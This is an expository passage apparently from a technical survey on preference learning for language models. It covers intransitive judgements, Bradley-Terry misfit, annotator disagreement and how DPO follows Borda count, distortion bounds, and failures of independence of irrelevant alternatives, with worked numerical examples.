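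Chawla, Thompson and Young found evidence of widespread intransitivity with a more sensitive test. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. They repeated each comparison with four prompts and in both orders. They measured how far preferences fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A is preferred to B and B to C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as each of the other two.

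In nearly every case, the shortfall was larger than random noise around a single ordering would explain, even with the prompt and order held fixed. The typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. A shortfall can also occur without a cycle, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60.

Some of the violations were real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent orderings, much like the voters in Condorcet's paradox. In most cases, mixtures of up to five Bradley-Terry models predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single one. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish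 such a mixture from noise correlated between items.

Intransitivity also appeared on questions with a single correct ordering. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to mix orderings that ranked Denver third among the 50 cities with one that ranked it 41st. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples. This intransitivity reflects inconsistency about a fact, so a model trained with a loss that captured it would learn the same inconsistency.

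A cycle rate alone cannot show whether a Bradley-Terry model fits. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators who follow the model exactly judge each pair once. Their answers will form a cycle 12.7% of the time, which is higher than most of the rates for the better judges. Under the model, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely because the log-odds around the triple add up to zero. Cycles are therefore evidence of misfit only if one direction is more common than the other over repeated judgements. In the 0.8 example, one cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) occurs 51% of the time and its reverse 0.8%.

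None of these studies reports how often people's judgements of text form cycles. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons but tested only the language models for transitivity. Most of their source material comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it has a higher vote score despite being posted later. Such data cannot contain a cycle, because the scores put the comments in order. The same is true when developers build pairs from a judge model's separate scores for each response, as they did for Apertus 1.5. A lack of cycles in a preference dataset may therefore reflect only how developers built it.

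### Representation and aggregation errors

Whether a cycle affects a reward model also depends on whether the model represents the responses differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies models that turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the reward from it, so two responses with the same embedding must receive the same reward.

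Let $\bar p$ be the pooled probability that annotators prefer one response to another. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that the embedding $\phi$ cannot distinguish from this one. For any reward that depends only on the embedding, the excess loss is exactly

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

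where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows $\bar p$ and $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The split is exact because both $\tilde p_\phi$ and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ are constant over pairs with the same embeddings, so averaging over those pairs replaces $\bar p$ with $\tilde p_\phi$ in the second term.

Dong, Yu and Poupart call the first term the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost. Wills and colleagues describe them as representation and aggregation errors. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost from fitting a single reward to the preferences that remain visible. The same split applies to DPO, with the implicit reward in place of $r$.

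Their example uses the three-voter cycle, in which each preference has probability 2/3. Response A has one feature, B has another and C has both. An embedding that records only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C. On average, A and C beat B half of the time, so every preference looks 50-50 and equal rewards fit perfectly. If developers draw responses uniformly, the embedding loss is 0.038 and the agreement cost is zero. An embedding that records both features reveals the cycle, and the best reward then has an embedding loss of zero and an agreement cost of 0.038.

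The richer embedding moves the error from one term to the other without changing the total. More generally, adding information to an embedding can never increase the lowest achievable total, because the reward need not depend on the new information. Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the richest representation can be suboptimal therefore cannot hold for the best possible fit to the exact preference probabilities. A richer embedding can do worse with finite data, but that is ordinary overfitting and does not require cycles.

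They tested the split on synthetic data, people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the embedding dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The lowest achievable sum cannot rise as the dimension grows, so the increase at higher dimensions must come from how they fitted or constrained the rewards. In the DPO version, they kept one policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards over responses with the same embedding, so the results do not show what DPO would learn if it were retrained with each embedding.

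The agreement cost can also arise without a cycle. In the 0.7 example, it accounts for all of the excess loss if the embedding distinguishes all three responses. Their general lower bound on this cost can be positive without a cycle because it is a weighted form of triangle-curl. It equals 1/18 of the average squared sum of log-odds around a triple, with less weight on triples that contain a very one-sided preference. For the three-voter cycle, the bound is 0.012, about a third of the true cost.

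The paper also considers training in rounds, where responses with high rewards become more common in the next round's comparisons. Neither error is guaranteed to shrink between rounds, and the process can settle only when every response still in the data has the same reward. This update has no penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy, so the result does not directly apply to repeated rounds of DPO that keep the original reference.

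## Annotators who disagree

Annotators who are each consistent can still produce a Condorcet cycle when developers pool their choices. Pooled preferences can also fail to fit any Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle, even if no two annotators rank a pair of responses in opposite orders. When annotators want different things, DPO can favour the response with the lower average reward.

### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

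Suppose half of the annotators give responses A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent between all three. Every annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model. The first half prefer A to B with probability 0.88 and the second half with probability 0.5, so the pooled probability is 0.69, and the same is true for B over C. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched both pooled probabilities would give A over C a probability of 0.83, but the pooled figure is only 0.74. The first half already prefer A to B 88% of the time, so doubling the reward gap raises their preference only to 98% for A over C, while the indifferent half stay at 50%.

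Shirali and colleagues prove that some mixtures of Bradley-Terry models fit no single Bradley-Terry model. Others do fit one, as in the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite rankings.

The Bradley-Terry model always fits pooled preferences between only two responses, because a single reward gap can match a single probability. But the fitted gap can have the opposite sign to the average gap. For example, three equally large groups could have reward gaps of 5, −1.5 and −1.5 between a first and a second response. The average gap is 0.67 in favour of the first response. The groups prefer that response with probabilities of 0.993, 0.182 and 0.182, which average 0.453, so DPO learns a gap of −0.19 and ranks the second response higher. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of 0.5, DPO's policy generates the first response 45% of the time, whereas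 the optimal policy for the average reward would generate it 66% of the time.

A stronger preference in the first group would not change this result, because its members already choose the first response almost every time. Even an infinite gap would raise the pooled probability only to 0.455.

### The step that fails

Shirali and colleagues repeat the DPO derivation with annotators of several types. Let $r_u$ be the reward function of type $u$, and suppose the developer wants the policy that maximises the average of these rewards minus the usual KL penalty. Write $\Delta_u = r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2)$ for the gap between two responses. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the same form as before, with the average reward in place of the single one, so its implicit reward satisfies

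$$\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_2) = \mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u].$$

The partition function still cancels, but the derivation fails at the next step, which requires the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y_1$. That probability is $\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$. DPO instead uses $\sigma(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u])$. The two generally differ because the logistic function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, so the average gap alone does not determine the probability.

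The average gap and the gap DPO learns are close when all the gaps are small, because the logistic function is nearly straight around zero. If the three groups' gaps were a tenth as large, at 0.5, −0.15 and −0.15, the average gap would be 0.067 and DPO would learn 0.063. The difference can become large when some people have strong preferences, because their votes don't fully reflect how much they care.

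### Borda count

If DPO does not rank responses by average reward, what does it rank them by? The earlier condition on wins implies that the implicit reward follows the Borda count when developers draw both responses in each pair independently from a distribution $\mu$. With several types of annotator, the Borda count of response $i$ is

$$\sum_j \mu_j\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(r_u(i) - r_u(j))\big].$$

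Shirali and colleagues link implicit reward to Borda count in their Proposition 4.2, which they adapted from a result for reward models by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023). *Distributional Preference Learning*, where that earlier result appears, treats the annotator's identity as "hidden context", which affects the label but is not an input to the reward model.

The pooled Borda count is also the average of each annotator's own Borda count, which lies between 0 and 1, because the order of averaging does not matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators always choose the response they like better and $\mu$ is uniform, each annotator contributes a response's percentile in their own ranking of all the responses. A response that an annotator loathes can therefore count the same as one that the same annotator finds slightly worse than the rest.

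They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the few who depend on it. Shirali and colleagues give a similar numerical example. Nine in ten annotators give two responses rewards of 0.5 and 1, while the tenth finds the second offensive and gives them 0.5 and −10. The second response has an average reward of −0.1, but it wins 56% of comparisons and DPO makes it more likely.

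Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. These assumptions are much like the noise account of the Bradley-Terry model. They fail for the Pell Grant because the grant divides people far more than other content does. The two rankings can differ even if the majority favours the response with the higher average utility in every pair, because Borda count also depends on the sizes of the majorities.

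### Sampling and middling responses

A true average reward does not depend on which responses developers choose to compare, but a Borda count does. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the pooled preferences, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 50.2% of the time, but $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 57% of the time and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ 52% of the time. Suppose developers draw $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often. If they draw $y_3$ less than about 3.7% of the time, DPO ranks $y_2$ first, in line with the average reward. If they draw $y_3$ more often than that, DPO ranks $y_1$ first.

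Noisier annotators can improve the ranking. If the developers draw all three responses equally often, DPO ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$. Halving every reward gap makes all the annotators' choices more random, but DPO then ranks $y_2$ above $y_1$ again, because smaller gaps fall closer to the straight part of the logistic curve.

Their second example concerns summaries. One type of user wants long summaries, another wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones.

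| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because types A and C both choose medium over short 73% of the time, which just outweighs type B's strong preference for short. Overall, annotators choose medium over short 50.3% of the time, and over long equally often.

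Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion, although the effect is very weak here. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, DPO generates medium summaries 33.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the reference policy and 26% for the optimal policy for the average reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures are 36% for DPO and 2% for the optimal policy. DPO's main failure is that it hardly moves from the reference policy, because opposing strong preferences cancel out in the votes.

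These pooled preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Short and long tie, and medium has the same small advantage over each, so the triangle-curl is zero. Even a perfect test of fit would detect no misspecification, yet DPO would rank the responses contrary to their average reward. If the developer cares about average reward, the strong reading of the equivalence can therefore fail even when the model fits the pooled preferences.

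### Evidence from surveys and a language model

Shirali and colleagues tested whether such cases arise outside constructed examples, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents favoured each answer, then calculated Borda counts as if the answers were responses in a preference dataset. Departing from uniform sampling changed the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and changed the top answer for 136. In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough.

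In one example, 5,101 people answered a question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely", and the researchers grouped people by political leaning. With uniform sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. The fourth answer had the highest average reward. A modest change in sampling moved the third answer out of first place.

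The survey results show that differences between real groups can be large enough to make Borda rankings depend on sampling, but not how often this happens with chatbot responses. Respondents each picked one answer rather than comparing pairs, so the researchers derived both the rewards and the pairwise preferences from a choice model. They also did not train a policy on these data.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B, an open language model, was trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot responses, relabelled to simulate disagreement between three types of user. One type preferred long conversations, another short ones and the third medium-length ones, and a randomly chosen type labelled each pair. The learned reward model ranked test pairs in agreement with the average reward 89.6% of the time, compared with 67.4% for DPO's implicit reward.

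Both methods learned from the same pooled labels and in theory have the same optimum, so the gap between those two figures does not measure the harm from disagreement. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised the figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. Disagreement therefore seems to account for about four percentage points in this experiment, and the 22-point gap that remains between the methods must have another cause.

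### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues use distortion, a quantity from voting theory, to measure how much average utility a method can lose. Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method returns, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get half the average utility they could have had.

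In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows a Bradley-Terry model in which the log-odds are $\kappa$ times the utility gap. (They write $\beta$ for this constant, which is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) A larger $\kappa$ means that choices follow utilities more reliably. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

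$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with unlimited users. If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D(\kappa)$ is about 2.34.

The proof places one valuable response, $a$, among many ordinary ones. With $\kappa = 4.6$, suppose $a$ has a utility of 1 for 19% of users and 0 for the other 81%, while every other response has a utility of 0 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The minority's strong preference for $a$ balances the majority's weak preference against it, so every pair of responses splits 50-50. The average utility of $a$ is 0.19, against 0.08 for any other response, but the data don't show which response is $a$.

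Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, matches this lower bound. DPO and two-stage RLHF do worse. The table gives the worst-case distortion for large $\kappa$.

| Method | No KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about $\kappa/2$ | at least about $\kappa/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
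| DPO and two-stage RLHF | between about $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2/4$ | at least exponential in $\kappa$ |

At $\kappa = 4.6$ without a KL constraint, the exact upper bound on DPO's distortion is 5.5. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of DPO and RLHF has no upper bound.

The exponential figure depends on a mismatch between the comparison distribution and the reference policy. Suppose 95% of users give responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 5% give them 0, 1 and 0. If 98% of the drawn responses are $c$, the fitted rewards of $a$ and $b$ depend almost entirely on how often each beats $c$. The minority's votes raise $b$'s win rate to 5.9%, compared with 5.0% for $a$, so $b$ gets the higher reward. Yet users prefer $a$ to $b$ 70% of the time, and $a$ has four times the average utility. This matters if the reference policy almost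 never generates $c$, because the KL constraint then forces a choice between $a$ and $b$.

Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the reference policy generates the comparisons, which is closer to common practice. Their bounds are also for the worst-case population, so they are of little use for predicting how RLHF performs on a typical one.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

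A better loss function cannot fix the problem on its own. The three groups with gaps of 5, −1.5 and −1.5 produce the same records as a population where everyone has a gap of −0.19. The average reward is higher for the first response in one population and for the second in the other, so any method that relies only on anonymous votes on this pair must misrank the responses in one of the populations.

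Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility for annotators who always choose the response they like better. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous model of choice (Proposition 5.1). One of their proofs multiplies everyone's rewards by a large factor and adds enough indifferent annotators to keep the average reward unchanged. As the factor grows, the votes on every pair approach 50-50, whatever the average reward is.

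Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement with distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. One version, trained on both kinds of label, attributed 47% of the variation in utility to hidden context, compared with 11% when trained on the helpfulness labels alone and 23% on the harmlessness labels alone.

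In the same experiment, pooling the labels made the reward model more likely to score a harmful answer above a safe one. The researchers tested this with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness labels. Scoring each response by the pessimistic end of its predicted range lowered the rate from 25% to 13%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

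Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of estimators cannot recover how much reward gaps vary between annotators from anonymous data without further assumptions. Distributional preference learning is consistent with this result because it infers the spread by assuming that the utilities of two responses vary independently and, in the version above, are normally distributed.

A single vote also leaves the source of disagreement unclear. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from forced choices by people with no preference, and proposes telling them apart by repeating questions and allowing annotators to abstain. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time each person takes to decide. In the psychological model it adopts, stronger preferences lead to faster choices, so a single timed answer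 gives some information about how strong the preference is. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, but careful annotators may need more than hasty ones.

### A correction from linked labels

The least demanding repair that Shirali and colleagues propose requires only knowing that the same person labelled two records. It improves DPO's approximation with the next term of a Taylor expansion. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average gap,

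$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

The variance measures how much annotators disagree about the gap. To estimate it, the developer trains a model on linked records to predict how likely one person is to make both of two given choices. If people differ, someone who has chosen $y_1$ once is more likely than average to choose it again, and the size of this effect gives the variance of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic function at $\bar\Delta$ gives the approximate variance of the gaps. The corrected loss multiplies the new term by a strength $\alpha$, where 0 gives ordinary DPO and 1 is the theoretical value.

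In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, the average reward was highest at two separate points, but ordinary DPO favoured the responses between them. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected policy favoured the two highest-reward points, and larger values of $\alpha$ strengthened this preference.

A Taylor expansion is only reliable when the gaps do not vary much, but DPO most needs correction when annotators disagree strongly. In the three-group example, even with exact probabilities, training from the reference policy with $\alpha = 1$ gives a gap of −0.51, which is further from the true average of 0.67 than ordinary DPO's −0.19. Using $\alpha = 2$ gives 0.66. But for two equal groups with gaps of 4 and −3, whose average is 0.5, ordinary DPO gets the order right and the correction with $\alpha = 2$ reverses it. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that a single value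 of $\alpha$ would work across a varied dataset.

### A loss that uses only unanimous records

With much more information, an exact method exists. Suppose developers know all the types, which are equally common, and collect one label from each type for every pair. Keep only the records on which all types agree. For $n$ types that follow Bradley-Terry models, the odds that a unanimous vote favours $y_1$ are

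$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{n\bar\Delta}.$$

Unanimous votes thus follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward gap is $n$ times the average gap. In Proposition 6.1, Shirali and colleagues use this to define a loss, which is the DPO loss on the unanimous records with the implicit reward gap multiplied by $n$. Given enough data, minimising this loss gives the optimal policy for the average reward.

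In the three-group example, unanimous votes favour the first response 88% of the time. The log-odds are 2, and dividing by three gives the correct average gap of 0.67. However, only 3.8% of records are unanimous, and the developer would discard the rest. The share discarded grows with the number of types. With ten types who are all indifferent, about one record in 500 would be unanimous.

Theorem 6.2 shows that, with more than three annotator types, a loss that depends on the prompt and responses only through the two policies' probabilities can find the optimal policy only if it ignores every record with disagreement. The reason seems to be that the odds of a split vote against its mirror image depend on which types are on each side, and the policy does not store that information. For unanimous votes, the odds of one outcome against the opposite one depend only on the average gap.

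In the Llama 3 8B experiment, the researchers redrew simulated votes for each pair of responses until all three types agreed, then used that label. This kept every pair, but real annotators would have had to judge some pairs many times. The improvement of about four points therefore reflects the benefit of unanimous labels but not the extra work of collecting them.

### Learning each person's rewards

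Theorem 6.2 restricts only methods that train the policy directly on the votes. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each annotator type, averaging the scores, and using the average to relabel the dataset. DPO can then train on the new labels. This uses all the data and converges to the right policy if the reward models converge, but it brings back the reward models that DPO was designed to avoid.

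Asking each annotator the same question repeatedly can replace knowledge of the annotators' types. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider many people who each judge one pair $d$ times. If someone chooses the first item $W$ times, one of their estimators scores that person's preference as $H_W - H_{d-W}$, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ and $H_0 = 0$. With a single judgement the score is 1 or −1, so averaging the scores amounts to counting votes. As $d$ grows, the score's expected value approaches the person's true log-odds. In the three-group example, the average score across people gives the right order once each person has judged the pair 11 times.

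Aiyer and Shao's method needs a number of repeats that grows only as $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two items, and they prove that no method can do better. A more obvious approach is to estimate each person's gap by maximum likelihood within the allowed range and then average the estimates. This can need repeats in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$, because cutting off extreme estimates biases them towards zero. Even a few repeats would be a large change from current practice. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had fewer than three votes per user across all comparisons. The theory also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, but someone who remembers their first answer will probably just repeat it.

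### EM-DPO and identifying hidden types

When nobody knows the annotator types in advance, a developer can try to infer them while training the policies. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis proposed EM-DPO, a version of DPO that does this using expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixtures. It alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and retraining one policy per type on records weighted by those probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a second step, MinMax-DPO, which chooses a single policy to minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best policy for that group.

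Shirali and colleagues object that expectation-maximisation adds complexity and is not guaranteed to find the right types. The data may not even determine the types. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Chidambaram and colleagues to argue that binary labels can mix the groups' preferences in ways that no method can undo without more structure. Raheja and Pochhi make the stronger claim that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more responses.

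Full rankings help distinguish disagreement from indifference. When two equally sized groups of annotators rank responses in opposite orders, their combined pairwise votes split evenly, as they would if every annotator were indifferent, but the full rankings reveal both groups.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, reports that pairwise comparisons identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, apart from exceptional cases, if there are at least five responses and data on every pair. The threshold is five because two groups of annotators comparing $m$ responses have $2(m-1)$ reward gaps plus one number for the first group's share of annotators, or $2m - 1$ unknowns. Four responses give 7 unknowns but only 6 pairwise probabilities, while five give 9 unknowns and 10 probabilities.

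This is consistent with Proposition 5.1, which requires a dataset size that works for every population with the same average rewards. Identification assumes unlimited data, and the indifferent annotators in the earlier proof can make the required amount arbitrarily large. Raheja and Pochhi's practical conclusion seems right for a typical language-model dataset, which has one pair per prompt. Without annotator identities, separating the types would depend on assumptions about how preferences carry over from one prompt to another.

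### The case against average reward

All these repairs aim at the average reward, or are judged by it. Shirali and colleagues defend this target by arguing that preference data cannot reveal a constant added to all of one annotator type's rewards, because it changes none of that type's choices. A sensible way of combining types should therefore give the same ranking after such a change. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards does this. Weighting each person equally then gives the average.

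In the summary example, maximising the lowest reward among the types selects the medium summary, which gives every type a reward of 1. Adding 10 to all the rewards of types B and C leaves every vote unchanged, but the rule then selects the long summary, so the argument excludes it. The argument does not exclude minimising the largest regret, which is the gap between a type's reward and the best reward it could have had, because a constant added to all of a type's rewards cancels in the subtraction. In the original example, ignoring the KL penalty, minimising the largest regret mixes short and long summaries equally and never generates medium ones.

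Average reward also requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which votes alone do not justify. As with annotator noise under a single reward, a Bradley-Terry fit measures each group's rewards relative to its own noise. If two groups care equally but one group's answers are four times as noisy, the noisier group's fitted reward gaps will be a quarter as large, and it will have a quarter of the influence. A method that learns personal rewards also gives people a reason to answer more consistently than their true preferences would lead them to. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain from misreporting their preferences under Borda count.

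People may also reject the average on its merits. In the three-group example, it lets one third of the annotators overrule the other two thirds because they care more. That seems right if they are students who need a grant, but much less so if they are fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count discounts them, which is sometimes an advantage. Shirali and colleagues call the choice a social and policy question. They accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight and that some people's choices may not come from a reward function. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for successful alignment with a varied population.

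Another option is to let the policy's responses depend on who is asking. If half of users want one response and half want the other, a policy that ignores this can satisfy at most half of them on average, while one that uses it can satisfy them all. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that learns such a policy from one comparison per user when developers know which groups each user belongs to. As data grow, it achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test with comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy.

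Brodkey and colleagues show that personalisation cannot improve the worst-case guarantee if the known groups are unrelated to preferences. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

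## Preferences that depend on context

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each response a reward that depends only on the prompt and the response. An annotator's choice can also depend on the other responses available, how the interface presents the responses, and circumstances or criteria that the annotator has in mind but the prompt omits. The other responses matter most when annotators choose from three or more at once. Presentation effects often end up in the learned reward, and unstated circumstances or criteria act like hidden disagreement between annotators.

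### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Plackett-Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two responses is the same whatever else is on offer. If $S$ is the set on offer, the model gives

$$P(y \mid x, S) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

For two responses in $S$, the ratio is $e^{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}$, which does not depend on the rest of $S$.

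The standard counterexample to IIA goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu and is now usually told about buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Under IIA, the car and the red bus must remain equally popular, and the two buses are interchangeable, so the model predicts a third of commuters for each option. But a new colour of bus gives drivers no reason to stop driving, so we would expect half of commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus.

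Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, apply the same idea to text. Suppose 60% of annotators like detailed answers and 40% like short ones. A prompt has two detailed answers, D1 and D2, with almost the same content, and one short answer, S. If annotators see only D1 and S, 60% choose D1, so the reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ in favour of D1. If they see all three, 40% still choose S and the other 60% split evenly between D1 and D2. The gap between D1 and S is now $\log(0.3/0.4) = -0.29$, so the same people appear to prefer the short answer.

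### Pairs, rankings and best-of-three choices

Fitting full rankings of the three answers gives yet another reward. Suppose the annotators who like detail always rank S last, the others always rank it first, and everyone orders D1 and D2 at random. Let $w = \exp(r_S - r_D)$, where $r_S$ is the reward of S and $r_D$ is the reward of D1 or D2. Minimising the Plackett-Luce loss gives $1.2w^2 + w - 0.8 = 0$, so $w = 0.5$ and each detailed answer's reward is 0.69 higher than S's. The gap is larger than for pairs because the annotators who put one detailed answer first always put the other second, and the loss counts that second choice as further evidence against S.

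The table shows what DPO learns from each type of record, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer a probability of 1/3.

| Records | Reward of detailed answers minus short | How often DPO's policy gives the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.41 | 0.9% |
| Best of three | −0.29 | 90% |
| Full rankings | 0.69 | 0.05% |

If the Plackett-Luce model were correct, the gap would be the same in all three rows. When independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails, the pairwise and ranking losses have different targets, and more data will not remove the difference.

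Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices from larger sets into pairs could be more robust. Splitting full rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, recovers the gap of 0.41. The conversion fails if annotators name only their favourite and the developer counts it as beating the other two. D1 then beats S in 30% of records and S beats D1 in 40%, so the gap is −0.29 again.

Switching to two-stage RLHF doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues prove that it has the same optimum as DPO for choices from sets of any size, if the reward loss has a minimiser. They also show that when there are two kinds of response and each annotator likes only one, the more popular kind gets the lower reward if its share of the responses in sets containing both kinds exceeds its share of the votes. In their simulation, 60% of people prefer the first kind and the reference policy generates it 80% of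 the time. With four responses per set, the first kind makes up 66% of the responses in mixed sets but wins 60% of the votes, so DPO learns to avoid it. This failure is therefore more likely when the reference policy already favours what most people like.

They also tested reward models on real text, using the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, with instructions to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of unseen choices correctly. When each training query instead had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. The condition above predicts this, because GPT-4 wrote 75% of the answers but won only about 70% of the votes. The three-to-one design makes the failure easy to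 produce, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary data.

### Similarity and decoy effects

A population with fixed but varied tastes can explain the bus example. The attraction effect, or decoy effect, is harder to explain. Suppose an accurate but long answer and a short answer with one small error each get half the votes. The developer then adds a decoy that is as long as the accurate answer but contains an error. The decoy is clearly worse than the accurate answer but not clearly worse than the short one. The accurate answer looks better beside the decoy, and its share might rise to 60%.

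Fixed rewards cannot produce that rise, because an extra option could only take votes away from the others. This holds even if the rewards differ between annotators and include random noise, as long as the noise does not depend on which options are on offer. In 1993, Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson modelled such effects by adding to each option's own value a term for its advantages over the other options on offer. The value of a response then depends on the set, so no function $r(x,y)$ can represent it. Showing annotators only two responses at a time rules out decoys within a record, but splitting a ranking of four to nine responses into pairs does not, because the annotator has already seen them all together.

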